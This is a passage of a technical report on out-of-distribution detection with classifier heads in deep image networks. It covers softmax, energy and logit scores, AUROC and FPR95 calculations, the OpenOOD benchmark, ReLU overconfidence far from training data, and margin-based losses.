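# Classifier heads for out-of-distribution detection and safety monitoring in deep networks

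## What a classifier head is and how detection of unfamiliar inputs is measured

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of object in a photograph or twenty subjects of a newsgroup post. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the network's training data, especially inputs that belong to none of its classes. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, so a food classifier will label a selfie as some dish. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and a more serious one, a self-driving car that should warn its driver and hand over control when it meets a scene outside its training.

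Researchers have tried to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs by making changes at nearly every point in the network. Some redesign the head, the small final stage that produces the class scores. Others keep the head and change how they interpret its output, or change the training. A detector's good results may therefore come from the head, the layers beneath it, the scoring formula or an easy test.

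### From image to label

CIFAR-10 is a standard research set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. Researchers often classify them with ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Each photograph enters the network as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), which successive layers transform into 512 numbers. These 512 numbers are the *feature vector*, written $h$, and the layers that produce it are the *feature extractor*. The rest of the network is the *classifier head*.

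In most networks the head is linear. Each class $k$ has its own list of weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, and its raw score, the *logit*, is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

The *softmax* function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose there are only three classes, and the cat photograph gets logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for deer. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4, so the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. The predicted class is cat. Logits of 1, 0 and −2 would have given the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax discards their overall level, even if it carried some information about how familiar the image was.

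The head here has 5,130 parameters, while the extractor has roughly 11 million. Training adjusts the two together, because errors at the head pass back through every earlier layer. Changing the head before training therefore changes the features as well, so a comparison of two networks trained with different heads also compares two different extractors.

### Where a detector attaches

The least demanding methods, called *post-hoc*, leave the trained network alone and compute a new score from its logits or features. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced an early example, ODIN. It divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before the softmax. It also nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to have more effect on familiar images. The network's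 weights and predicted labels stay the same. On a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with crops from Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken photographs in 200 classes, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

A second option is to replace the head. ARPL, one of the methods tested in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), learns a "reciprocal point" for each class and trains the network to keep that class's features far away from it. This approach overlaps with post-hoc scoring. OpenMax replaces the softmax layer with one that estimates the probability of an unknown class, but it needs no retraining, and *OpenOOD v1.5* classifies it as a post-hoc method.

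The remaining option is to add a second head beside the first. RotPred, another method in that comparison, trains the second head to predict how far an image has been rotated and computes its detection score from both heads. This training also changes the features the heads share, so any gain may not come from the second head alone.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Data from the same source as the training set is *in-distribution* (ID). Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of *out-of-distribution* (OOD) in earlier work and propose their own. They call a distribution OOD relative to another if nearly all its probability lies where the other has almost none. By this definition, a car is OOD for a dataset of animals.

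An input can differ from the training data in two ways. *Semantic shift* introduces classes the network never trained on. *Covariate shift* changes the input's appearance but not its correct label, as with a blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog. Yang and colleagues write $P(X)$ for the distribution of inputs and $P(Y)$ for that of labels; covariate shift changes only $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ and therefore $P(X)$ too. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in the labels given the inputs while $P(X)$ stays fixed. Yang and colleagues' definition fits the benchmarks better, because the 2024 definition, read literally, describes the same pictures under new labels, and a photograph of an unknown animal is a new picture.

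In most work on OOD detection, the goal is to detect semantic shift, and the classifier is expected to handle covariate shift. Whether that expectation is appropriate depends on the use. Yang and colleagues note that for a medical image classifier, it may be safer to reject any image that deviates at all from the training images.

*Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the training classes, and *far-OOD* inputs clearly differ from them. For a CIFAR-10 network, photographs of other single objects, such as bottles or apples, are near-OOD, and images of digits are far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), which introduced the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, treats data as near-OOD if it differs from the training data only by semantic shift, and as far-OOD if it also has an obvious covariate shift.

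*Open-set recognition* is an older name for much the same problem, which is to classify the known classes correctly and detect the unknown ones. To test a method, open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, train on some classes and treat the rest as unknown, whereas OOD researchers take unknown inputs from other datasets. Open-set work also discourages extra training data, which many OOD methods use freely. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found a strong correlation between performance on the two. Zhang and colleagues go further and treat the two problems as the same.

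### The first baseline

Work on unknown inputs predates deep networks. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces it to novelty detection in the early 2000s and open-set recognition in the early 2010s. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave the task its present form in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They asked whether a trained classifier will misclassify a given test example, and whether that example comes from a different distribution than the training data. To answer both questions, they used the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the probability that a softmax classifier already assigns to its top class.

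The absolute value of the MSP is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class got an average probability of 91%, partly because softmax exponentiates the logits and so inflates small leads. The MSP was still useful for ranking inputs. A randomly chosen real digit had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, and the figure was 95% for CIFAR-10 photographs against pictures of scenes. It was much lower when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the figure was 80% against words in tweets and only 61% against words in blog posts, where 50% is guessing.

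Hendrycks and Gimpel also beat their own baseline in some tests with an early example of a second head. They added a decoder that reconstructs the input and, on top of it, a small module trained to distinguish clean examples from artificially noised ones. In their speech tests, the module raised the average detection score from 80% to 97%. Most of those tests mixed background noise into familiar speech, so the result mainly concerns covariate shift, though the module also beat the baseline on Chinese speech (90% against 79%).

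### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

That ranking percentage is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots correct detections against false ones as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Papers differ on whether a higher score means a more or less familiar input. In this report, a higher OOD score means a less familiar input, so the MSP is negated. One minus the MSP gives the same ordering and is easier to read.

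Suppose five ID photographs have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50, and five OOD photographs have 0.08, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD photograph with an ID one. The OOD photograph at 0.08 outscores two of the ID photographs, the one at 0.40 outscores four, and each of the other three outscores all five. That makes 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 correct pairs, and an AUROC of 21/25 = 0.84. (A tie would count as half.)

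*FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at a single threshold, set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to be just above 0.50. Two of the five OOD photographs, at 0.08 and 0.40, fall below it, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. In a test with 9,000 ID images, the detector could reject 450 of them.

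The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the ID photograph at 0.50 had scored 0.95 instead, perhaps because it was a bad picture, the AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.72. FPR95 would jump from 40% to 100%, since the threshold would have to rise above every OOD score. Larger samples reduce this effect, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs.

The false positive rate also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above, and *AOE* (2026), which describes a method that trains with outlier data, does the same. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the ten scores above, that threshold is 0.08 and flags three of the five ID photographs, giving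 a rate of 60%. The AUROC is 0.84 under either convention.

Accuracy would be a worse measure than AUROC or FPR95 because it depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on that rate, although in use it largely determines how many alarms are false.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

For years nearly every paper chose its own OOD datasets, which made results hard to compare. OpenOOD uses the same datasets for every method. Version 1.5 has four standard settings, each with a training set and two groups of OOD data. The largest, ImageNet-1K, contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column gives the AUROC, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues measured for the MSP baseline.

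| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | MSP, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.0 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.3 / 77.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.0 / 85.2 |

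The near and far labels mean slightly different things in different settings. For the CIFAR settings, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so for ImageNet they grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined. On CIFAR-100, the baseline does slightly worse on the far group.

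ODIN's later results show how much the test matters. Liang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.1 for ODIN on the Tiny ImageNet crops, against 95.3 for the MSP baseline. In the OpenOOD setting for CIFAR-10, ODIN falls behind MSP in both the near and far groups, with AUROCs of 82.9 and 88.0. The network, the OOD images and the tuning all differ between the two experiments, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. Tuning is a plausible cause, because Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set, while OpenOOD uses separate validation images whose classes do not occur in the test.

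Recent work suggests that these precautions matter. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors whose weights are fitted to images from the same OOD dataset used to test them. Holding out the whole dataset shows that most of the reported gain comes from recognising that dataset, which testing on fresh images from it does not reveal. Tuning a single constant on the benchmark's own validation data did not inflate the results in this way. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a cruder error, labelling a class as OOD when the network has already trained on it.

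OpenOOD also has a *full-spectrum* setting, which adds images of familiar classes with a changed appearance (blurred images, drawings, new photographs) to the ID side. A good detector should accept these. On ImageNet-1K, the MSP baseline's near-OOD AUROC drops from 76.0 to 60.8 in this setting, and most other detectors also lose more than ten points. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which proposed the setting, attributes such losses to detectors relying on changes in appearance when they should be detecting new classes.

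## The softmax head and why it can be confident far from its training data

A linear head computes a logit $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for each class, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities $p_k$. If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top class gets a probability of 0.665. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels, so the top probability is still 0.665. Multiplying the original logits by 10 makes the gaps between them ten times as wide and raises the top probability to 0.99995.

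Softmax discards only this shared level. The probabilities still determine the gap between any two logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, but not whether the logits were 2, 1, 0 or 12, 11, 10. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes softmax as discarding the "absolute magnitudes" of the logits, which is right about the level, though softmax preserves the gaps.

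The probabilities must also sum to one, so a classifier can't assign high probability to two classes at once. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, give the example of a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. For a picture containing both animals, it may output 0.5 for each, even if it has found strong evidence of both.

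Training also encourages wide gaps between logits. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the first class is correct, logits of 2, 1, 0 give a loss of 0.41, while logits of 20, 10, 0 give the same predicted label but a loss of only 0.00005. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) finds that the logits can keep growing after the network classifies most training examples correctly, and proposes a loss that depends on the direction but not the length of the logit vector. Some margin losses instead remove the incentive by no longer penalizing an example once the correct class's logit leads by a large enough margin.

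### Growth along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, wide gaps are almost unavoidable far from the training data. Wide gaps on the training data would not by themselves imply this. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the network is a linear function of its input plus an offset. The input space therefore splits into finitely many regions, each with its own function of this kind.

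The proof follows an input $x$ as a factor $\alpha$ scales it up, which traces a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there. From that point on, each logit has the form

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k,$$

where the slope $s_k$ and the offset $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest slope leads class $j$ by $\alpha(s_k - s_j) + (a_k - a_j)$, and this lead grows without limit. The top probability is

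$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}},$$

so it tends to one. With slopes of 2, 1 and 0 and no offsets, this is the earlier example again: a top probability of 0.665 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$.

The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear function, apart from the offset, within a region. Ties for the largest slope then occur only in a negligible set of directions, which is why the result holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. If the constant is 1,000, the input has to be about 1,000 times further out to reach the same confidence.

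Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test images anyway, they took random noise images and found the smallest scaling factor that raised a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so they also clipped those values back into it. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. These images are strange, however, since a factor of 8.1 leaves about seven in eight pixel values at the maximum.

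Hein and colleagues also found inputs within the valid pixel range that received overly high confidence. The CIFAR-10 network gave ordinary noise images an average confidence of 0.825, compared with 0.949 for real test images. When they adjusted each noise image to maximise the confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 of the full range, the average rose to 1.000 for all four training sets. The AUROC for separating real images from noise by confidence fell to 0.035 or below, meaning that nearly every real image received lower confidence than the adjusted noise.

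### An extra class that grows faster

Hein and colleagues' remedy, ACET, adds noise images to each training batch, searches around each one for the variant the network classifies most confidently, and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on that variant. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on adjusted noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112. Its AUROC against CIFAR-100 photographs barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852, so training on noise did not help with unfamiliar objects. The theorem still applies to the retrained network. The median scaling factor rose to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

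A change to the head can remove the far-away failure altogether. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add one class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its logit from the squares of the features:

$$z_{K+1} = w_{K+1} \cdot h^2 + b_{K+1},$$

where $h^2$ squares each entry of the feature vector and every weight in $w_{K+1}$ is positive. If the features grow in proportion to $\alpha$, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to $\alpha$ as well, while the extra logit grows with $\alpha^2$ and must eventually overtake them.

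Suppose the ordinary logits are $2\alpha$, $\alpha$ and 0, and the extra one is $0.5\alpha^2 - 5$. At $\alpha = 1$ the extra logit is −4.5, and the top class's probability stays almost exactly 0.665. The extra logit equals the largest ordinary logit at about $\alpha = 5.7$. At $\alpha = 10$ it is 45, against 20 for the best ordinary class, so the extra class gets practically all the probability. The softmax has $K+1$ outputs, and the probability of the extra class serves as the OOD score.

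Rashid and colleagues tested their method, PreLoad, on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise moved equally far in a random direction. In every test, standard networks had an FPR95 of at least 99.4%, while PreLoad had 0%. Adding an extra class with an ordinary linear logit was unreliable, with an average FPR95 from 0% to 100% depending on the data.

PreLoad's squared logit fixes the overconfidence far from the training data described in the theorem, but it makes little difference to the separate problem of recognising unknown objects in realistic images. For CIFAR-10, the FPR95 averaged over six OOD sets was 51.1% for the standard network, 6.0% for PreLoad and 5.7% for an extra class with a linear logit. For CIFAR-100, it was 77.2%, 25.9% and 27.5%. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from the 300,000 additional images that both extra-class methods trained on as examples of unfamiliar data.

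Rashid and colleagues also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded however far away the input is. But bounded logits can still be far apart, and a gap of 10 is enough for a probability of 0.99995.

### Scores that reread the logits

Four common post-hoc scores need only the logits (higher again means less familiar):

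- **MSP score:** $1 - \max_k p_k$
- **Entropy:** $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when the probabilities are equal
- **Maximum logit:** $-\max_k z_k$
- **Energy:** $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$

The first two use only the probabilities, so they can't depend on the level that softmax discards. The maximum logit and the energy do.

| Logits | MSP score | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
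| 2, 1, 0 | 0.335 | 0.832 | −2 | −2.41 |
| 12, 11, 10 (10 added) | 0.335 | 0.832 | −12 | −12.41 |
| 20, 10, 0 (multiplied by 10) | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | −20 | −20.00 |

The MSP and entropy usually give similar results. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that detection results from the MSP were highly correlated with those from a measure closely related to entropy.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the maximum logit as a detection score for classifiers with many classes. When several classes resemble one another, a familiar image can have high logits for all of them. If three logits equal 10, the top probability is at most one third, which looks uncertain, but the maximum logit is still 10. The advantage nearly disappears when the classes are few and distinct. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 90.08 for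 the MSP and 90.22 for the maximum logit. The maximum logit is still used as a baseline, for example in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026). The other high logits also carry useful information. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined them with the maximum logit and reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

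Energy takes all the logits into account, but the largest dominates. The negative of the energy is never below the maximum logit and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced energy as an OOD score for ordinary classifiers and derived its relation to the MSP:

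$$\log \max_k p_k = E + \max_k z_k,$$

where $E$ is the energy. In the example, −2.41 + 2 = −0.41, the logarithm of 0.665. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high maximum logit, so in the MSP the two signals partly cancel. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

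On a CIFAR-10 network, switching from MSP to energy helped mostly at the strict threshold used for FPR95, and much less in the overall ranking that AUROC measures. Averaged over six OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while AUROC rose only from 90.90 to 91.88. AUROC fell on two of the six sets, including SVHN, where it dropped from 91.89 to 90.96 even though FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%.

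Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that higher energy means a less likely input. The training loss can't guarantee this. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, so the network could add the same constant to all of an input's logits without changing the loss. Still, there is reason to expect low energy on familiar data. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, gradient descent pushes the logits in the proportions +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. These changes sum to zero, but energy depends more on the larger logits, so the step lowers it. The same holds for any correctly classified training example. How training changes the energy of inputs outside the training set depends on the features.

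The maximum logit and energy scores also have problems with far-away inputs. If the largest slope along a ray is positive, the top logit grows without limit, and both scores increasingly mark the input as familiar. Rashid and colleagues' far-away tests included networks fine-tuned with an energy loss and extra OOD images. For four of the five training sets, these networks wrongly accepted every far-away input at the FPR95 threshold.

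### Differences the last layer removes

Every score in the table is computed from the logits, so none of them reflects information that the linear layer removes. Suppose a feature vector has three entries and there are two classes, with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Changing the third entry from 0 to 1,000 changes neither logit. The directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit make up the *null space* of the layer.

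*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined how the head's null space affects the energy score. If the features of an unfamiliar image differ from those of a familiar one only by a vector in the null space, the two images have the same energy, however far apart their features are. This space is often large. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features and ten classes, it has at least 502 dimensions. The MSP is also unchanged when all logits rise by the same amount, which adds one more dimension if the ten weight vectors are linearly independent.

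Some directions outside the null space affect the logits only weakly. The *least singular value* of the weight matrix is the smallest change in the logits that a unit feature change orthogonal to the null space can produce. If it is close to zero, a large difference in features may barely change the energy.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose two changes. They insert an additional linear layer that reduces the feature vector to fewer dimensions before the final layer, and they add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the least singular value shrinks. They applied both to methods that already train with artificial outliers. One is VOS, which samples outliers in feature space, and another is Dream-OOD, which creates outlier images with an image generator. These are the best results they report:

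| Training data and method | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VOS | 33.66% | 28.22% | 92.15 | 94.78 |
| CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD | 50.96% | 42.77% | 88.06 | 89.98 |
| ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD | 39.33% | 36.50% | 91.84 | 92.74 |

The gains are real, but a smaller null space probably does not explain them. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. For CIFAR-10, that combined layer still maps the original features to ten logits, so it removes at least as many directions as before. The null space shrinks only relative to the new, shorter feature vector. The results also fit this explanation poorly. Reducing the CIFAR-10 features to ten, which leaves the final layer with practically no null space, raised the FPR95 of VOS above its unmodified level, to 37.61%. On ImageNet-100, using the penalty without the extra layer raised FPR95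 from 39.33% to about 65%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that the penalty disturbed an already trained final layer. The extra layer may help mainly by changing what the network learns and where VOS places its artificial outliers.

Another response is to measure what the logits leave out. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* describes ViM as projecting the features into a null space and turning the result into an additional "virtual" logit.

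### Why softmax confidence often works anyway

Softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images better than one would expect given these weaknesses. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that it typically achieves AUROCs between 75% and 99%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points. They give two reasons, one about the head and one about the features.

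Pearce and colleagues found that the class weight vectors in trained networks tend to have similar lengths and point in roughly evenly spaced directions, about 120 degrees apart when there are three classes. At the usual threshold, the MSP flags an input only if the input's features lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of 95% of the training data. Even spacing helps detection by enlarging the region where this happens.

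To check that the arrangement matters, they trained a small network on three MNIST digits several times, fixing the head's weight vectors in a different arrangement each time. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but the versions differed widely in how well they detected pictures of clothing, and only the evenly spaced and the freely trained heads achieved high AUROCs. This is unusually direct evidence that the arrangement of a head's weight vectors can affect detection without affecting accuracy, although the features adapted to each head during training and the task was very easy.

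The reason to do with features is that a deep network filters its input for whatever distinguishes the training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those patterns in the usual combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter or to point in an unusual direction. Leaving out the offset, a logit can be written as

$$z_k = \|w_k\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weights of class $k$. Halving the length of $h$ turns logits of 2, 1, 0 into 1, 0.5, 0 and lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.506. An unusual direction also lowers the confidence if the weight vectors are evenly spaced.

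Pearce and colleagues tested the filtering on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. They fed a trained network about 100 million random patterns and collected those it classified most confidently. These patterns were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits.

This also explains why the theorem of Hein and colleagues is less relevant to photographs than it may appear. In a plot with two input coordinates, the obvious way to move far from the data is to scale up a training point, which lengthens its feature vector and raises the confidence. The network also has little to filter out. An unfamiliar photograph has the same range of pixel values as a familiar one and usually produces a shorter feature vector. The adjusted noise images show that confident mistakes exist within that range, but researchers had to search for them.

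Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of the error in softmax-based OOD detection comes from the softmax and how much from the features. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4. A density model fitted to the same features, which flags anything outside the training clusters, reached 92.6. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, either because OOD features land in regions of high confidence or because some training images are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score of 100 to *feature overlap*, where familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same features.

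The split depends on an accurate density model, since any error in the model counts as overlap. It also varies widely between datasets. For the network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the softmax accounts for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5, whereas for CIFAR-100 the figures are 2.0 and 17.5.

Starting from better features nearly closed the gap. With a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five other datasets, entropy averaged 99.5 and the density model 100.0. The test was also easier, because those datasets (satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants) have little in common. Pearce and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases like this, where the training classes are clearly distinct and the OOD images come from an unrelated dataset.

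## Margin and cosine heads

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gaps between logits widen, even on training examples that the network already classifies correctly, whereas a margin loss stops falling once the gaps reach a fixed size. The idea comes from the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that predates deep networks and places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. An SVM head uses weights and offsets to compute logits in the same way as a softmax head, and also predicts the class with the highest logit. The two differ only in the training loss, so if an SVM head detects unfamiliar inputs better, the reason must be how that loss affects the weights and the features.

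### The hinge loss

Let $y$ be the correct class and $\mu$ the margin. Each wrong class $k$ has an error

$$e_k = \max(0,\; z_k - z_y + \mu),$$

which is zero once the correct logit leads that class by at least $\mu$. The multi-class hinge loss is the sum or the average of these errors. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct and a margin of 1, every error is zero. So is the gradient, and the example no longer changes the network. Cross-entropy on the same logits is 0.41, and each training step still widens the gaps. If the logits were 1.5, 1 and 0, the second class would have an error of 0.5. Gradient descent would then raise the first logit and lower the second by equal amounts, and leave the third alone.

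A margin means little unless something also limits the weights, because a network can turn a lead of 0.1 into a lead of 1 by multiplying its weights by ten. SVMs therefore penalise long weight vectors. With two classes, labels $t$ of +1 and −1, and the offset left out, one common version minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_n \max(0,\; 1 - t_n\, w\cdot h_n)^2,$$

where $C$ sets how much the errors count against the length of the weights. The score $w \cdot h$ reaches 1 at a distance of $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so shorter weights mean a wider empty strip.

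Many early systems fitted an SVM to the features of an already trained network. Tang (2013), in *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines*, instead trained the whole network through the SVM loss, with one SVM per class separating it from the others. The gradient of each SVM's loss with respect to the feature vector $h$ is $-2Ct\,w\max(0, 1 - t\,w\cdot h)$, which is zero once the example is on the correct side of the margin.

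This loss gave a test error of 11.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.0% for softmax, and 0.87% on MNIST digits, compared with 0.99%. The softmax network on CIFAR-10 made more mistakes even though its cross-entropy was much lower (0.072 against 0.353, including the weight penalties). When Tang continued training the finished SVM network with softmax, its error gradually rose towards 14%. This suggests that the improvement came from the loss rather than a lucky starting point. The networks were small by later standards, and Tang did not test the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

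The hinge loss controls the logits only at the training examples. The head is still linear, so a class's score keeps rising as the features move in the direction of its weight vector. With weights of (1, 0) and no offset, a feature vector of (2, 0) scores 2 and one of (200, 0) scores 200, even if no training example lies near the second. The flat boundaries separate the classes from each other but don't limit how far any class extends. One-class SVMs do try to enclose the training data, but they usually serve as separate detectors. Hein and colleagues' theorem on growing confidence also applies here, because it depends on the form of the network and not on the training loss.

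### Why averaging stops training too early

Modern networks trained with the plain multi-class hinge loss tend to be less accurate than those trained with cross-entropy. Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, attribute this to averaging the errors over classes and images. For example, late in training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an image may have only one rival class left inside the margin, with an error of 0.5. The average over all classes is then 0.0005, whereas with ten classes it would be 0.05. Averaging over the images in a batch shrinks the loss further, since most of them have no errors left. The gradient shrinks by the same factors, so learning nearly stops while the network still makes mistakes. Summing the errors would avoid this, but the loss would then be very large at the start of training, when almost every rival has an error, and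 would depend on the number of classes.

Their alternative, *high error margin* (HEM) loss, averages only the errors that are at least as large as the mean error $\bar{e}$ over all $n$ classes:

$$L_{\text{HEM}} = \frac{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[e_k \geq \bar{e}]\; e_k}{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[e_k \geq \bar{e}]}, \qquad \bar{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Across a batch, HEM averages the loss over only the images whose loss is above zero. A single remaining error of 0.5 now gives a loss of 0.5, whether there are ten classes or a thousand.

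The table compares the losses on four sets of logits that Spratling and Schütt use as examples. The first class is correct and the margin is 0.5.

| Logits | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Averaged hinge | HEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | right | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, −0.7 | right, narrowly | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0, −3.5 | wrong | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | wrong | 1.74 | 0.625 | 1.50 |

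Cross-entropy is lower for the wrong prediction in the third row than for the clear, correct one in the first because of the logit of −3.5. Cross-entropy depends on the sum of all the exponentials, so a network can reduce it by lowering the logit of a class that already scores below the correct one, without fixing the wrong class that scores above it. In the third row, the hinge errors don't depend on the fourth class, and they grow with the amount by which the second class's logit exceeds the correct class's.

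The margin columns above follow the formulas. The paper's table lists different values for these losses, such as 0.77 instead of 0.60 for HEM in the third row. Its values match the square roots of the errors, which rank the rows in the same order.

HEM changes the averaged hinge loss by leaving out the zeros and dropping errors below the mean. An ablation suggests that leaving out the zeros accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gain. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this change raised accuracy from 70.13% to 74.94%. Dropping the small errors as well gave 74.95%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to average over, all versions scored about 93.8%. This fits the explanation that the plain loss does worse on CIFAR-100 because it averages over many classes. The ablation covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show which change matters for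 unfamiliar inputs.

### The HEM study

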